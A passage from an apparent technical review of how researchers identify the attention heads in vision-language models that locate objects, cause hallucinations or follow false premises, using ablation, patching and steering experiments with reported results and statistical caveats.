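Even with inert tokens excluded, the score still consists of attention weights, and a head's output also depends on its value vectors. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, instead measured how much each head contributes to the right answer. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and for each model they used 200 COCO images whose main object it had named correctly.

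To block a head's access to the image, Kim and colleagues replaced the key and value vectors of its image tokens with averages from 100 other images, so the head could still process text. They blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and in 80 percent of cases no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the score for the right word. They suspect that many heads carry the same information, so others make up for the blocked one.

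Their solution, head attribution, blocks many heads at once. For each image, they blocked a random 75 percent of the heads, recorded the score for the right word, and repeated this 10,000 times with different random sets. They then fitted a linear regression:

predicted score = b + sum of θ(h) × x(h) over all heads h

Here x(h) is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The score runs from 0 with all heads blocked to 1 with all heads intact, so a coefficient θ(h) of 0.1 means that keeping head h raises the predicted score by a tenth of that range. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the regression explained 82 percent of the variation in scores on combinations of heads that were not used to fit it, so adding up the heads' effects works fairly well. The method takes about 0.8 GPU hours per image, or 160 for the full set.

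Kim and colleagues checked the ranking by blocking every head and then restoring heads in order of their coefficients. They reached 80 percent of the full score with fewer heads this way than when they ordered heads by image attention, by the effect of blocking each head alone, or at random. The heads that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers.

They found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its image attention. In the LLaVA models, for example, many early heads attend strongly to the image but contribute almost nothing to the answer. However, their measure of image attention may exaggerate the mismatch, because it averages over all of the roughly 20 text tokens in the prompt. Their own tests showed that image information enters almost entirely at a few tokens at the end, where the prompt marks the start of the model's answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three of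 these tokens were enough to preserve 98 percent of the score that the most important heads produced. A head that attends to the image only at those three tokens would have a low average but could still have a large coefficient. Kang and colleagues' attention sum avoids this problem because it uses only the last text token.

Attention was a better guide to which parts of the image mattered than to which heads mattered. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression with image tokens in place of heads, weighting each head's attention by that head's contribution. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between the attention a token received and its effect on the answer was 0.70.

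Localization heads may also differ from the heads with the largest coefficients. Kim and colleagues list the five heads that contributed most to the answer for each of three pictures, showing a dog, a boat and a donut. Neither of LLaVA-1.5-7B's top two localization heads appears in any of the lists. Three images are very little evidence, but the result fits the finding that models use largely separate heads to locate objects and to classify them. Head attribution is closer than localization to the task of naming objects in a caption, but Kim and colleagues used only correct answers about the most prominent object in each picture. Their coefficients therefore don't measure which heads contribute when a model names something that isn't there.

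## Selecting heads by removing or replacing their output

Head attribution shows which heads help a model name an object correctly. To find the heads that contribute to a wrong answer, such as "bench", researchers change a head's output, run the model again and check whether it is less likely to write that word. They do this because attention maps can't show whether a head's output affected the answer.

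### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a head's contribution. Zero ablation sets the head's output vector to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with an average, which reduces the risk of values that never occur in normal operation, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output from a second run of the model on a different input. Path patching refines this by letting the replacement affect later parts of the model only through chosen connections.

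*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) describes ablation as a test of necessity and patching as a test of sufficiency. If removing a head makes a wrong answer disappear, the model needed that head to produce the answer. If copying a head's output from one run into another also transfers the first run's answer, the head carries enough information to determine the answer.

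The two tests can give different results for the same head. Suppose a head produces the same vector whether or not the prompt contains a false claim. Removing the head could ruin the answer, but patching its output from one prompt into the other would change nothing. Patching finds only heads whose output differs between the two inputs, so the choice of inputs determines which kind of error it can trace.

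Testing every head separately takes one run per head, or 1,024 runs for each caption in LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) instead uses attribution patching, an approximation that estimates the effects from gradients and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

Researchers have applied these tools to three different errors:

- In free captioning, the model adds a bench that is in neither the picture nor the prompt.
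- With a false premise, the prompt itself mentions the bench, for example by asking what color it is, and the model goes along with it.
- In a conflict with prior knowledge, the object is in the picture but looks unusual, and the model answers from what it learned in training, so it calls a blue banana yellow.

The false information comes from a different place in each case, so the heads that cause one error need not cause the others.

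### Heads that favor hallucinated words in captions

Yang and colleagues studied free captioning. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 images from COCO's training set in detail and used the image labels to divide the object words into hallucinated and grounded ones. Then they removed one component at a time by zero ablation and recomputed the probability of the words that the intact model had written. The influence score of component c on a caption is

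I(c) = (1/m) × sum of [P(word) − P(word without c)] over all hallucinated words

where m is the number of hallucinated words. Both probabilities are for the same image, prompt and preceding text. A positive score means that the hallucinated words become less probable without c. Because the preceding text stays fixed, the score doesn't show what caption the model would have written without the component.

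Removing a layer's attention module had on average about 3.5 times as much effect as removing its feed-forward network, although the attention modules have half as many parameters. Yang and colleagues therefore scored each of the 1,024 heads individually.

A head that helps to produce every kind of object word would get a high influence score without being a specific cause of hallucination. To exclude such heads, the researchers compute the same score for grounded words and subtract it:

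contrastive score = I(hallucinated words) − I(grounded words)

Suppose that removing a head lowers the probability of hallucinated words by 0.010 on average and that of grounded words by 0.002. Its contrastive score is 0.010 − 0.002 = 0.008. A head whose removal lowers both by 0.012 scores zero, although it affects hallucinated words more. A head also scores 0.008 if removing it lowers the probability of hallucinated words by only 0.002 and raises that of grounded words by 0.006.

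The scores on the map for LLaVA-1.5-7B are shown on a scale from −0.01 to 0.01, so one head shifts the balance between false and correct words by about a percentage point at most. The researchers call the heads with the highest scores hallucination heads. They set no fixed threshold, but usually take the top 20 in this model.

The subtraction helps select heads that are better targets for reducing hallucination. Yang and colleagues selected 20 heads by each score and, during captioning, switched off each head's attention to text whenever it was too high, a method they call AD-HH. CHAIR_S fell from 51.8 to 41.8 percent with heads chosen by the plain influence score, and to 29.6 percent with heads chosen by the contrastive score.

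The ranking is also fairly stable. Scores from 500 images had a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores from 1,000 images. Using mean ablation instead of zero ablation gave a correlation of 0.96, and using log-probabilities instead of probabilities gave 0.89. The log-probability check matters because a probability near zero cannot fall much further, so a difference between hallucinated and grounded words could partly reflect their starting probabilities.

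### What hallucination heads have in common

The top 20 hallucination heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B lie mostly in the middle and late layers. The 20 heads with the lowest contrastive scores, which favor grounded words, also lie mostly in these layers, so the two groups can't be distinguished by layer.

The two groups differ more clearly in what they attend to. Yang and colleagues compared attention to image tokens with attention to the instruction and the caption so far, leaving out the system prompt because it often acts as an attention sink. Hallucination heads attended to text 4.75 times as much as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for the other group. The image therefore received about 17 percent of this combined attention in hallucination heads and 43 percent in the other group.

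However, high attention to text isn't enough to identify a hallucination head. Head 4 in layer 31 also attends mostly to text but has no influence on hallucination. Yang and colleagues suggest that such heads keep the language fluent. They treat text attention as a symptom rather than a criterion for selecting heads.

The researchers think the hallucination heads inherited their behavior from the language model. To test this, they gave LLaVA and its base model, Vicuna-7B, the same question and caption, with a placeholder replacing the image for Vicuna, and compared the attention maps over the caption. The cosine similarity between the two models' maps was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the lowest-ranked head. For MiniGPT-4 and its base model, Llama-2-7B, the values were 0.93 and 0.59. When the researchers repeated LLaVA's training on image instructions, the attention maps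 of the top three hallucination heads also changed more slowly than those of the three lowest-ranked heads.

These findings agree, but they aren't fully independent. A head that attends mostly to text would probably change little when the model starts to receive images, whether or not it caused hallucinations.

Larger models seem to have fewer such heads. Yang and colleagues counted the heads whose contrastive score exceeded a quarter of the model's highest score, and found 42 in LLaVA-7B (4.1 percent of all heads), 37 in LLaVA-13B (2.3 percent) and 10 in LLaVA-34B (0.3 percent). The models also differ in their language models and training data, which could account for part of the trend. Because the threshold depends on the highest score, one exceptionally high-scoring head would also lower the count, even if the other heads were unchanged.

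### Heads that drive or resist a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used patching to study how five models with seven or eight billion parameters respond to false premises. They call their method path patching, but by their description it replaces a head's whole output, which is activation patching. Their questions come from MMMC, a collection of images with pairs of questions. In each pair, one question assumes something that contradicts the image and the other does not.

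For each question, the researchers compare the false answer with the true one:

L = log P(false answer) − log P(true answer)

They call this the hallucination advantage, and it is positive when the model prefers the false answer. They run the model on both questions, copy one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run, and measure the change:

importance = L(misleading run) − L(misleading run with the copied output)

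For example, suppose a model is given a picture of a dog and a question that assumes a cat, and it assigns a probability of 0.60 to "cat" and 0.30 to "dog". Then L = log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. If patching one head changes the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.40, L falls to log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22, and the head's importance is 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47. This is a driving head, because its original output raised the probability of "cat" relative to "dog". If patching another head changes the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.20, L rises to 1.25 and the importance is −0.56. That head's original output reduced the model's preference for "cat", so it is a resisting head.

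Jiang and colleagues averaged each head's importance over 256 questions about objects. In all five models, both kinds of head were concentrated in the middle and deep layers, and the driving effects had the larger total, on average 1.51 times that of the resisting effects. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2 percent of the resisting total, compared with 14.0 percent of the driving total for the top five driving heads. On these averages, the top five driving heads have a smaller combined effect than the top five resisting heads (1.51 × 0.14 = 0.21 against 0.27, as fractions of the resisting total), so the driving total is larger because it includes many weaker heads.

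The ranking identified driving heads more reliably than resisting heads. When the researchers split the 256 questions in half and ranked the heads separately on each half, the two top-30 lists shared 79.6 percent of their driving heads and 64.7 percent of their resisting heads.

Patching one head at a time doesn't show what happens when the model writes an answer without a whole group of heads, so Jiang and colleagues tested this by zero ablation on 500 new questions. Removing driving heads lowered the rate of answers that followed the false premise in every model, and removing resisting heads raised it. Removing equal numbers of both often brought the rate back close to its original level or above it, as one would expect if the strongest resisting heads have large effects. Removing the same number of random heads changed little. For the driving heads, the rates on the test set's object questions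 were:

| Model | Driving heads removed | Rate before (%) | Rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4 | 66.1 |

The driving heads clearly contribute to the error, but at least half of the false answers remain in every model, and about 85 percent remain in Qwen3-VL. Jiang and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole model, although the driving heads cluster in certain layers. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control.

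The labels describe a head's effect on misleading questions, not its general purpose. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images with wrong captions and asked it to report either the image or the caption. They then multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors between −10 and 10. Multiplying head 26 in layer 13 by 10 raised accuracy on captions from 86.0 to 96.3 percent and lowered accuracy on images from 91.7 to 73.5 percent. This head favors the caption even when the model is asked about the image, and a head that strengthens the text is a problem only in such cases, where the model should rely on the image. Scaling head 14 in layer 11 improved accuracy on both, to 92.3 percent for captions and 95.2 percent for images, so this head seems to help the model follow the instruction.

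### Heads that copy a wrong count

A prompt can also contain a false number. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three models how many objects were in a picture and kept the pictures each model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than there were, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models usually corrected the number when the picture had two to four objects, but when it had more than four, the share of answers that repeated the false number approached 80 to 90 percent.

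The researchers applied mean ablation to each head, replacing its output at every position with its average over all positions in the same input. They ranked heads by how often this changed the answer from the false count to the true one, and then removed the top heads together. They chose the size of the group separately for each model, which gave three heads for Qwen2-VL-7B and ten for the other two models. As a control, they removed equally many random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of answers that repeated the false count:

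| Model | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 |

The share of answers with the true count rose from 31–46 percent to 71–78 percent. This effect is much larger than the one Jiang and colleagues found, with far fewer heads, and it holds against a stricter control.

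Many of these heads are in the first layers, unlike those in the other two studies. Heads 3 and 6 of the first layer rank highest in both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. The two models have different vision encoders but the same language model, Qwen2, and they share half of their top ten heads. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the copying comes mainly from the language model. The type of error can't fully explain why the heads are in earlier layers, since Jiang and colleagues also studied false premises. Another reason may be that a false number appears in the prompt as a single digit, and removing an early head at every position corrupts that digit before later layers can copy it. The two studies also have no model in common.

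Attention maps would not have identified these heads. The strongest head in LLaVA-OneVision attends almost entirely to nearby text, while the strongest in Janus-Pro attends mainly to image tokens. A search for heads with high text attention would have missed the Janus-Pro head.

The heads also seem to matter little when there is no false premise. After Rudman and colleagues removed them, accuracy on POPE stayed the same in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in each of the other two models. Accuracy would probably have improved more if the same heads caused ordinary object hallucination, although POPE doesn't test free-form captions.

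### Heads that bring in stored knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues tested how five models handle conflicts between an image and prior knowledge. They showed the models recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models were good at reporting the color in the picture. When asked for the usual color, they often gave the pictured color instead, and accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 percent. In these errors, the image overrides the prior knowledge the user asked for, which is the opposite of what happens when a model calls a blue banana yellow.

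To find the heads involved, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 per model. They patched each head's output at the last position of the prompt, in both directions between the two questions. The effect is a restoration score:

R = (gap after patching − gap before patching) / (gap in the source run − gap before patching)

The gap is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". Suppose it is 3 for the question about the usual color and −2 for the question about the picture. If copying one head's output from the picture run into the usual-color run reduces the gap from 3 to 1, then R = (1 − 3)/(−2 − 3) = 0.4. Copying that head's output reproduces 40 percent of the difference between the two runs.

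Only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had effects that stood out from the rest. Lietzow and colleagues then removed all the heads that moved the answer towards the source run. This changed 68 to 96 percent of the correct answers about the usual color but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers about the picture, so the removal didn't simply damage the models. Evidently, the models need these heads to answer from memory and, without them, answer from the image instead.

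The asymmetry depends partly on how the researchers selected the heads. When they kept the question the same and patched between the original and the recolored image, they found a different but overlapping set of heads. Removing that set changed up to 40.6 percent of the answers about the image. Answering from the image is therefore harder to disrupt than answering from memory, but it also depends on particular heads.

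The experiment includes only cases in which the model had used its knowledge correctly, so it doesn't test whether removing the knowledge heads would stop a model from calling a blue banana yellow.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the case where a model calls a blue banana yellow, but patched whole layers instead of heads. They copied vectors from a run with a normal yellow banana into a run with the blue one. Replacing the vectors at all positions changed 60 to 84 percent of answers from the visible color to the usual one. Replacing only the image positions had most or all of that effect. Replacing only the last position changed 0 to 1 percent of answers.

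Lietzow and colleagues, by contrast, found large effects at the last position, but their patching compared two questions about the same image, and the last position has access to the question. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared two images. When they changed only the last position, later layers could still read the blue banana from the unchanged image tokens. Editing heads only at the last position can therefore miss heads that matter at earlier positions, a limitation that Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge.

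### Where removing a head can mislead

A coding mistake can make an ablation meaningless. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a program that set part of the attention module's output to zero after the output matrix had mixed the heads, when the correct place to intervene is before that matrix. In GPT-2 small, a text-only model with 144 heads, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of scores had no top-five heads in common.

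Even a correct zero ablation puts the model in a state it never reached in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the varying part. If later layers rely on a constant contribution from a head, zero ablation can make the head look important even though it carries no information about the particular image. Yang and colleagues found that the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly changed their ranking of heads. Jiang and colleagues, however, used zero ablation because mean ablation made the generated text unstable.

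A larger problem is redundancy, which Kim and colleagues also found when they blocked one head at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lietzow and colleagues changed 68.4 percent of the answers that the model gave from memory by removing 21 heads together, but removing the strongest single head changed only 9.4 percent. For 85.5 percent of the answers that changed when the group was removed, removing any one head was not enough. The problem was smaller in PaliGemma 3B, where removing one head changed 58.7 percent of the answers. Counting changed answers also misses partial effects, because removing many of the group's heads individually weakened the original answer without changing it.

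Other heads can also compensate after a removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such self-repair in several language models, though it was incomplete and varied from head to head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether a ranking can find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. When they first removed the three main heads and then ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, the figure was 94 percent.

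Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already present in the intact model. They studied true-or-false judgments in four text-only language models and found components that work against the main signal. The contribution of such a component follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the main signal is removed, and "own" is what the component contributes without that signal. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 after the removal, a gain of 2. If the main signal had contributed 5, removing it would lower the total by only 3, and a researcher would underestimate the signal's importance. Of the 81 components that the main signal could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Ahmad and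 colleagues also note that zero and mean ablation correspond to different values of λ depending on the input, so neither removes a fixed amount of the signal.

Removing heads in groups avoids some of these problems, but removing too many can undo most of the benefit. In Qwen2-VL, removing the top three copying heads corrected 67.1 percent of the false counts, removing the top five corrected 66.9 percent, and removing the top ten corrected only 3.4 percent. Rudman and colleagues think the additional heads were needed for generating text in general. Each of the ten had corrected some answers when removed alone, so this drop could not be predicted from their individual scores.

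A head can also have a real effect without being specific to the error. Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for copying words, and on new examples their effect was far larger than that of random heads, even those from the same layers. But removing them also hurt the model on arithmetic, and in a larger second run, chance could explain the difference between the two tasks. The contrastive score of Yang and colleagues only partly guards against this. It compares hallucinated object words with grounded ones, so a head with a high score may still be important for verbs, numbers or sentence structure.

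## Checking that the model uses the selected heads

A head can attend to the right object, as localization heads do, and still have no effect on the answer, because its output contains little information about the object or because other heads supply the same information.

Researchers check whether the model uses the selected heads by intervening on them in one of two ways. Steering forces the heads to attend to a chosen region, to see whether the answer changes to match that region. Masking removes the heads' contribution or blocks their attention to the image, to see how much less likely the model is to give the right answer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) calls the property tested by steering "steerability" and the one tested by masking "necessity". A set of heads can have one without the other. Forcing heads to attend elsewhere might change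 an answer that the model normally produces without them. Steering heads that the model does need might change nothing, because the other heads can still attend to the whole image.

### Gaze Heads, tested by steering

To find heads whose attention follows the question, Gandikota and Bau placed six comic panels side by side and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each head, they recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt to each panel. The head's gaze score is

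gaze score = (1/6) × sum of A(k, k) for k = 1 to 6

where A(k, k) is the attention on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that puts 40 percent of its attention on the right panel every time scores 0.40. A head that puts only 1 percent of its attention on the image can't score above 0.01, however well it follows the question. The 100 heads with the highest scores, out of 1,152, are the Gaze Heads.

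To steer them, the researchers added a very large number to the raw attention scores of one panel's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other panels. They then asked for the main action in the strip, and another model, Claude Sonnet, decided which panel the answer matched best. They did this for each panel of 500 new strips. The table shows how often the answer matched the chosen panel, where guessing would give 16.7 percent:

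| Heads steered | 10 heads (%) | 100 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gaze score | 45.3 | 83.1 |
| Most image attention for their layer | 10.0 | 69.0 |
| Localization heads | 24.3 | 60.2 |
| Random heads from layers 20–35 | 9.8 | 14.6 |

Steering all 1,152 heads produced unusable text. Steering the Gaze Heads also worked on COCO photographs, where the model named the object in the chosen region 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 25.9 percent when steering random heads. The method was much less effective in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where its best result on comics was 39.0 percent.

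The score for random heads depends on how the researchers chose and scored them. When they drew the heads from all heads with below-median gaze scores, the result rose from 14.6 to 38.6 percent. They also counted an answer as a miss if it was nearly identical to the unsteered answer, so heads with no effect would score close to zero rather than 16.7 percent. The Gaze Heads still score much higher in either case.

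Even if steering works, the Gaze Heads may perform only one step of the task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified 32 heads that read the next item from the image, and 23 of them are among the 100 Gaze Heads, compared with about three expected by chance. It also identified 16 heads involved in producing language, none of which are Gaze Heads.

### Visual retrieval heads, tested by masking

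Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used the other kind of test. They gave a model a photograph and a phrase from RefCOCO and had it write the coordinates of a box around the object the phrase describes. For each head, they added up the attention from the answer tokens to the image tokens inside the true box. The 20 heads with the highest average over 200 examples are the model's visual retrieval heads.

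The researchers then set the output of these 20 heads to zero and counted how many boxes were still correct:

| Model | No heads removed (%) | Random heads removed (%) | Retrieval heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |

Seven other models showed the same pattern. The effect grows unevenly with the number of heads removed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five heads left 79.3 percent of the boxes correct, and removing ten left 9.7 percent, which suggests that the heads can partly replace each other. Removing localization heads did less damage than removing visual retrieval heads in all four models where Park, Choi and colleagues compared them.

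The models still wrote boxes in the right format but put them in the wrong place, so removing the heads had not simply broken their output. Performance on other tasks also fell. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a counting test dropped from 88.4 to 74.5 percent, whereas it was 89.6 percent after removing random heads.

However, setting a head's output to zero also removes anything the head took from the text. Kadir and Sonntag object that a drop in accuracy after masking isn't enough to distinguish heads that carry the relevant visual evidence from heads that matter for many purposes. The intact box format only partly addresses this objection, since masking a head that helps the model interpret the phrase "third from right" could also leave the format intact.

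### Both tests on the same heads

Neither group tested the other's heads, and the two studies differ in their tasks, interventions and random controls. Kadir and Sonntag therefore ran both kinds of test on Qwen3-VL-8B. They scored heads by their average attention to the region that the question was about, as the earlier studies had done, but varied three choices:

- The question refers to a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or to an object ("Find the truck.").
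- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the tokens of the answer.
- The images are strips of six comic panels or strips of six COCO photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways to score heads, and the researchers selected the top 100 from each. Gaze Heads correspond to a position question with attention measured from the last token, and visual retrieval heads correspond to an object question with attention measured from the answer. Changing the question or where the attention came from replaced about half of the selected heads.

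For the steering test, the researchers arranged four photographs from ImageNet, a large collection labeled by main object, in a two-by-two grid. Each of four answer options belonged to one cell of the grid. They compared the probabilities of the four answer letters directly, so the test needs no second model to judge the answers. If c is the correct option and d a random wrong one, the score is

steerability = average of [P(c | heads steered to c's cell) − P(c | heads steered to d's cell)]

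Suppose the probability of the right letter is 0.80 when the heads attend to the right cell and 0.65 when they attend to a wrong one. The score for that question is then 0.15. Any preference the model had for c before steering affects both terms equally, so it cancels out. A negative score means steering pushes the model away from the chosen cell.

For the masking test, the model had to choose which of four objects a photograph showed. The researchers blocked the selected heads' attention to all image tokens but let them continue to attend to text. They did this once with a photograph of the right object and once with a photograph of something that wasn't among the options:

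necessity = [P(c) − P(c | heads masked)] with the right photograph − [P(c) − P(c | heads masked)] with the wrong photograph

In a repeat of the test, one set of heads lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to 0.883 with the right photograph, a drop of 0.112. With the wrong photograph, the probability rose by 0.013, from 0.217 to 0.230. The necessity score was therefore 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

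The second term, which was meant to cancel general damage from masking, has little effect. With the wrong photograph, the model is already close to guessing among four options, so damage can hardly lower the average probability further. In practice, the score is the drop with the right photograph, so general damage needs a separate check.

### Why one random set proves little

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing what other heads would score. Layers differ in how much they affect the answer, so a random set drawn from the whole model may do worse just because many of its heads are in less important layers. Kadir and Sonntag therefore built layer-matched random sets. If the selected set has eight heads in layer 20 and three in layer 21, each random set has the same number in those layers, chosen from the heads that were not selected.

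They then ranked the selected set among the random ones and computed

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

where R is the number of random sets and b is the number that score at least as high as the selected set. The formula adds one to each number because it counts the selected set itself as one more draw. If the selection had no effect on the score, the selected set would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first in only 1 of R + 1 cases.

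With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With one random set, it is 1/2, because a selected set that is no better than random would still beat it half the time. If random sets all score close to zero, a single one gives a fair idea of the rest, but if their scores vary widely, it can make almost any selected set look good or bad.

Testing 12 sets also makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12. With only 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which the correction raises to 0.57, so no set could have passed. The researchers therefore drew 250 random sets for the two most promising selections, which lowered the smallest possible p-value to 1/251, or 0.004, and the corrected value to 0.048. Only those two selections passed, but the researchers didn't draw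 more random sets for the other ten, so the results don't show that the other ten had no effect.

### Which heads the model needs

The scores of all 12 sets were as follows, with a maximum of about 1 for either measure:

| Question about | Attention from | Necessity (comics) | Necessity (photos) | Steerability (comics) | Steerability (photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.159 |
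| position | question words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| position | answer | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| object | last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 | −0.132 |
| object | question words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| object | answer | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.102 |

The heads that Kadir and Sonntag found from the words of a question about an object had the two highest necessity scores, 0.116 and 0.126. These were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the mean of the 250 layer-matched random sets. All four sets found from the last token, including both versions of the Gaze Heads method, scored close to zero.

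The 100 heads that attended most to the image were no better, with a necessity score of −0.002, similar to their random controls. This is direct evidence that a model can do without heads that attend strongly to the image, at least on this task.

To check for general damage, the researchers masked the image attention of several sets of heads that might disrupt the model for other reasons, including heads with strong attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to text, all heads in three layers, and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. None scored above 0.025. Masking the text attention of most of these sets lowered accuracy by 23 to 78 percentage points on questions that the model could answer from text, so masking these heads could damage the model, but their image attention wasn't important for recognizing the object.

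Blocking even the most necessary set of 100 heads from the image had a limited effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability of 0.88. In contrast, removing only 20 visual retrieval heads ruined most of the model's boxes. Blocking was milder than removal because the heads could still use text, and choosing among four objects requires less precise information than writing coordinates. The remaining heads were evidently enough to recognize the object in most cases.

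The question format may also explain why last-token heads seemed unnecessary. Blocking the most necessary heads only at the last token gave a score of 0.000, while blocking them only at the other text tokens after the image gave 0.140. These other tokens include the answer options, so the model could have compared each option with the image before it reached the last token, where it only had to produce a letter. The same heads could matter more when a model writes a caption, because it has no list of options to compare.

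A second test, which controlled better for general damage from blocking heads, gave similar results. Kadir and Sonntag again used grids of four photographs, but blocked the selected heads from only one cell, either the one with the right object or another of equal size. They scored each set of heads by the difference in the probability of the right answer between these two cases. The highest possible score was 0.716. The sets found from question words or answers scored 0.18 to 0.38, and those found from the last token scored at most 0.007. Heads found from answers did much better here than in the first test, so their low scores in the table are partly due to the task.

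The result for question words also held in two smaller or older models, with lower scores of 0.054 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 for Qwen2-VL-7B. In a broader test of five other models, last-token heads scored at most 0.024 in four of them but 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B, so last-token heads are not weak in every model.

### Why random heads can steer too

None of the 12 selected sets steered better than its layer-matched random sets, and the lowest p-value was 0.14. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and sets with the same number of heads in each layer differed by as much as 1.1. How much the heads normally attended to the image didn't predict how well they steered.

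By contrast, the necessity scores of random sets had a standard deviation of only 0.007, so relying on a single random draw is a much bigger problem for steering than for masking. The control results of Park, Choi and colleagues are consistent with this. In each of their 11 models, removing random heads lowered box accuracy by at most eight points, while removing the retrieval heads lowered it by at least 56 points.

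These results come from photographs and answer letters, while Gandikota and Bau's 83.1 percent comes from comics and free text, so they don't refute that figure. In the earlier study, random heads from layers 20 to 35 also stayed below 16 percent for every number of heads tested, so one unlucky draw is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Gandikota and Bau never compared the Gaze Heads with many layer-matched sets. In a wider group of 11 tasks, Kadir and Sonntag found that a layer-matched random set achieved 73 percent of the steering effect of heads selected by the Gaze Heads method.

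The strength of the intervention may be part of the reason. Both studies added 10,000 to the raw attention scores of the chosen region and subtracted 10,000 from those of the rest of the image. Suppose a head normally puts 5 percent of its attention on the chosen region, 15 percent on the rest of the image and 80 percent on text. Adding 3 to a raw score multiplies its weight by about 20 before normalization, and subtracting 3 divides it by about 20. Steering at strength 3 therefore gives the chosen region 55 percent of the attention and leaves 44 percent on the text. Steering at strength 10,000 moves all of the attention to the chosen region, including what was on the text.

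Strong steering thus turns even a head that normally processes text into one that reads only the chosen region, which could give random heads large and erratic effects. In a small pilot, Kadir and Sonntag tried weaker steering with 200 questions and five random sets per selection:

| Heads found from | Selected set, strength 3 | Random sets, strength 3 | Selected set, strength 10 | Random sets, strength 10 |
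|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object question words, comics | 0.869 | −0.103 | 0.317 | 0.004 |
| Object question words, photos | 0.789 | 0.204 | 0.396 | 0.270 |

At strength 3, both selected sets steered better than all five of their random sets. The heads that the Gaze Heads method found on comics did too, but those it found on photographs did not. With five random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, and the researchers say that the pilot doesn't establish that weak steering is specific to the selected heads. The pilot does limit their main steering result to very strong steering. Gandikota and Bau's own test of different strengths doesn't settle the question, because it included no strengths between 1 and 10.

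### Heads that point and heads that write

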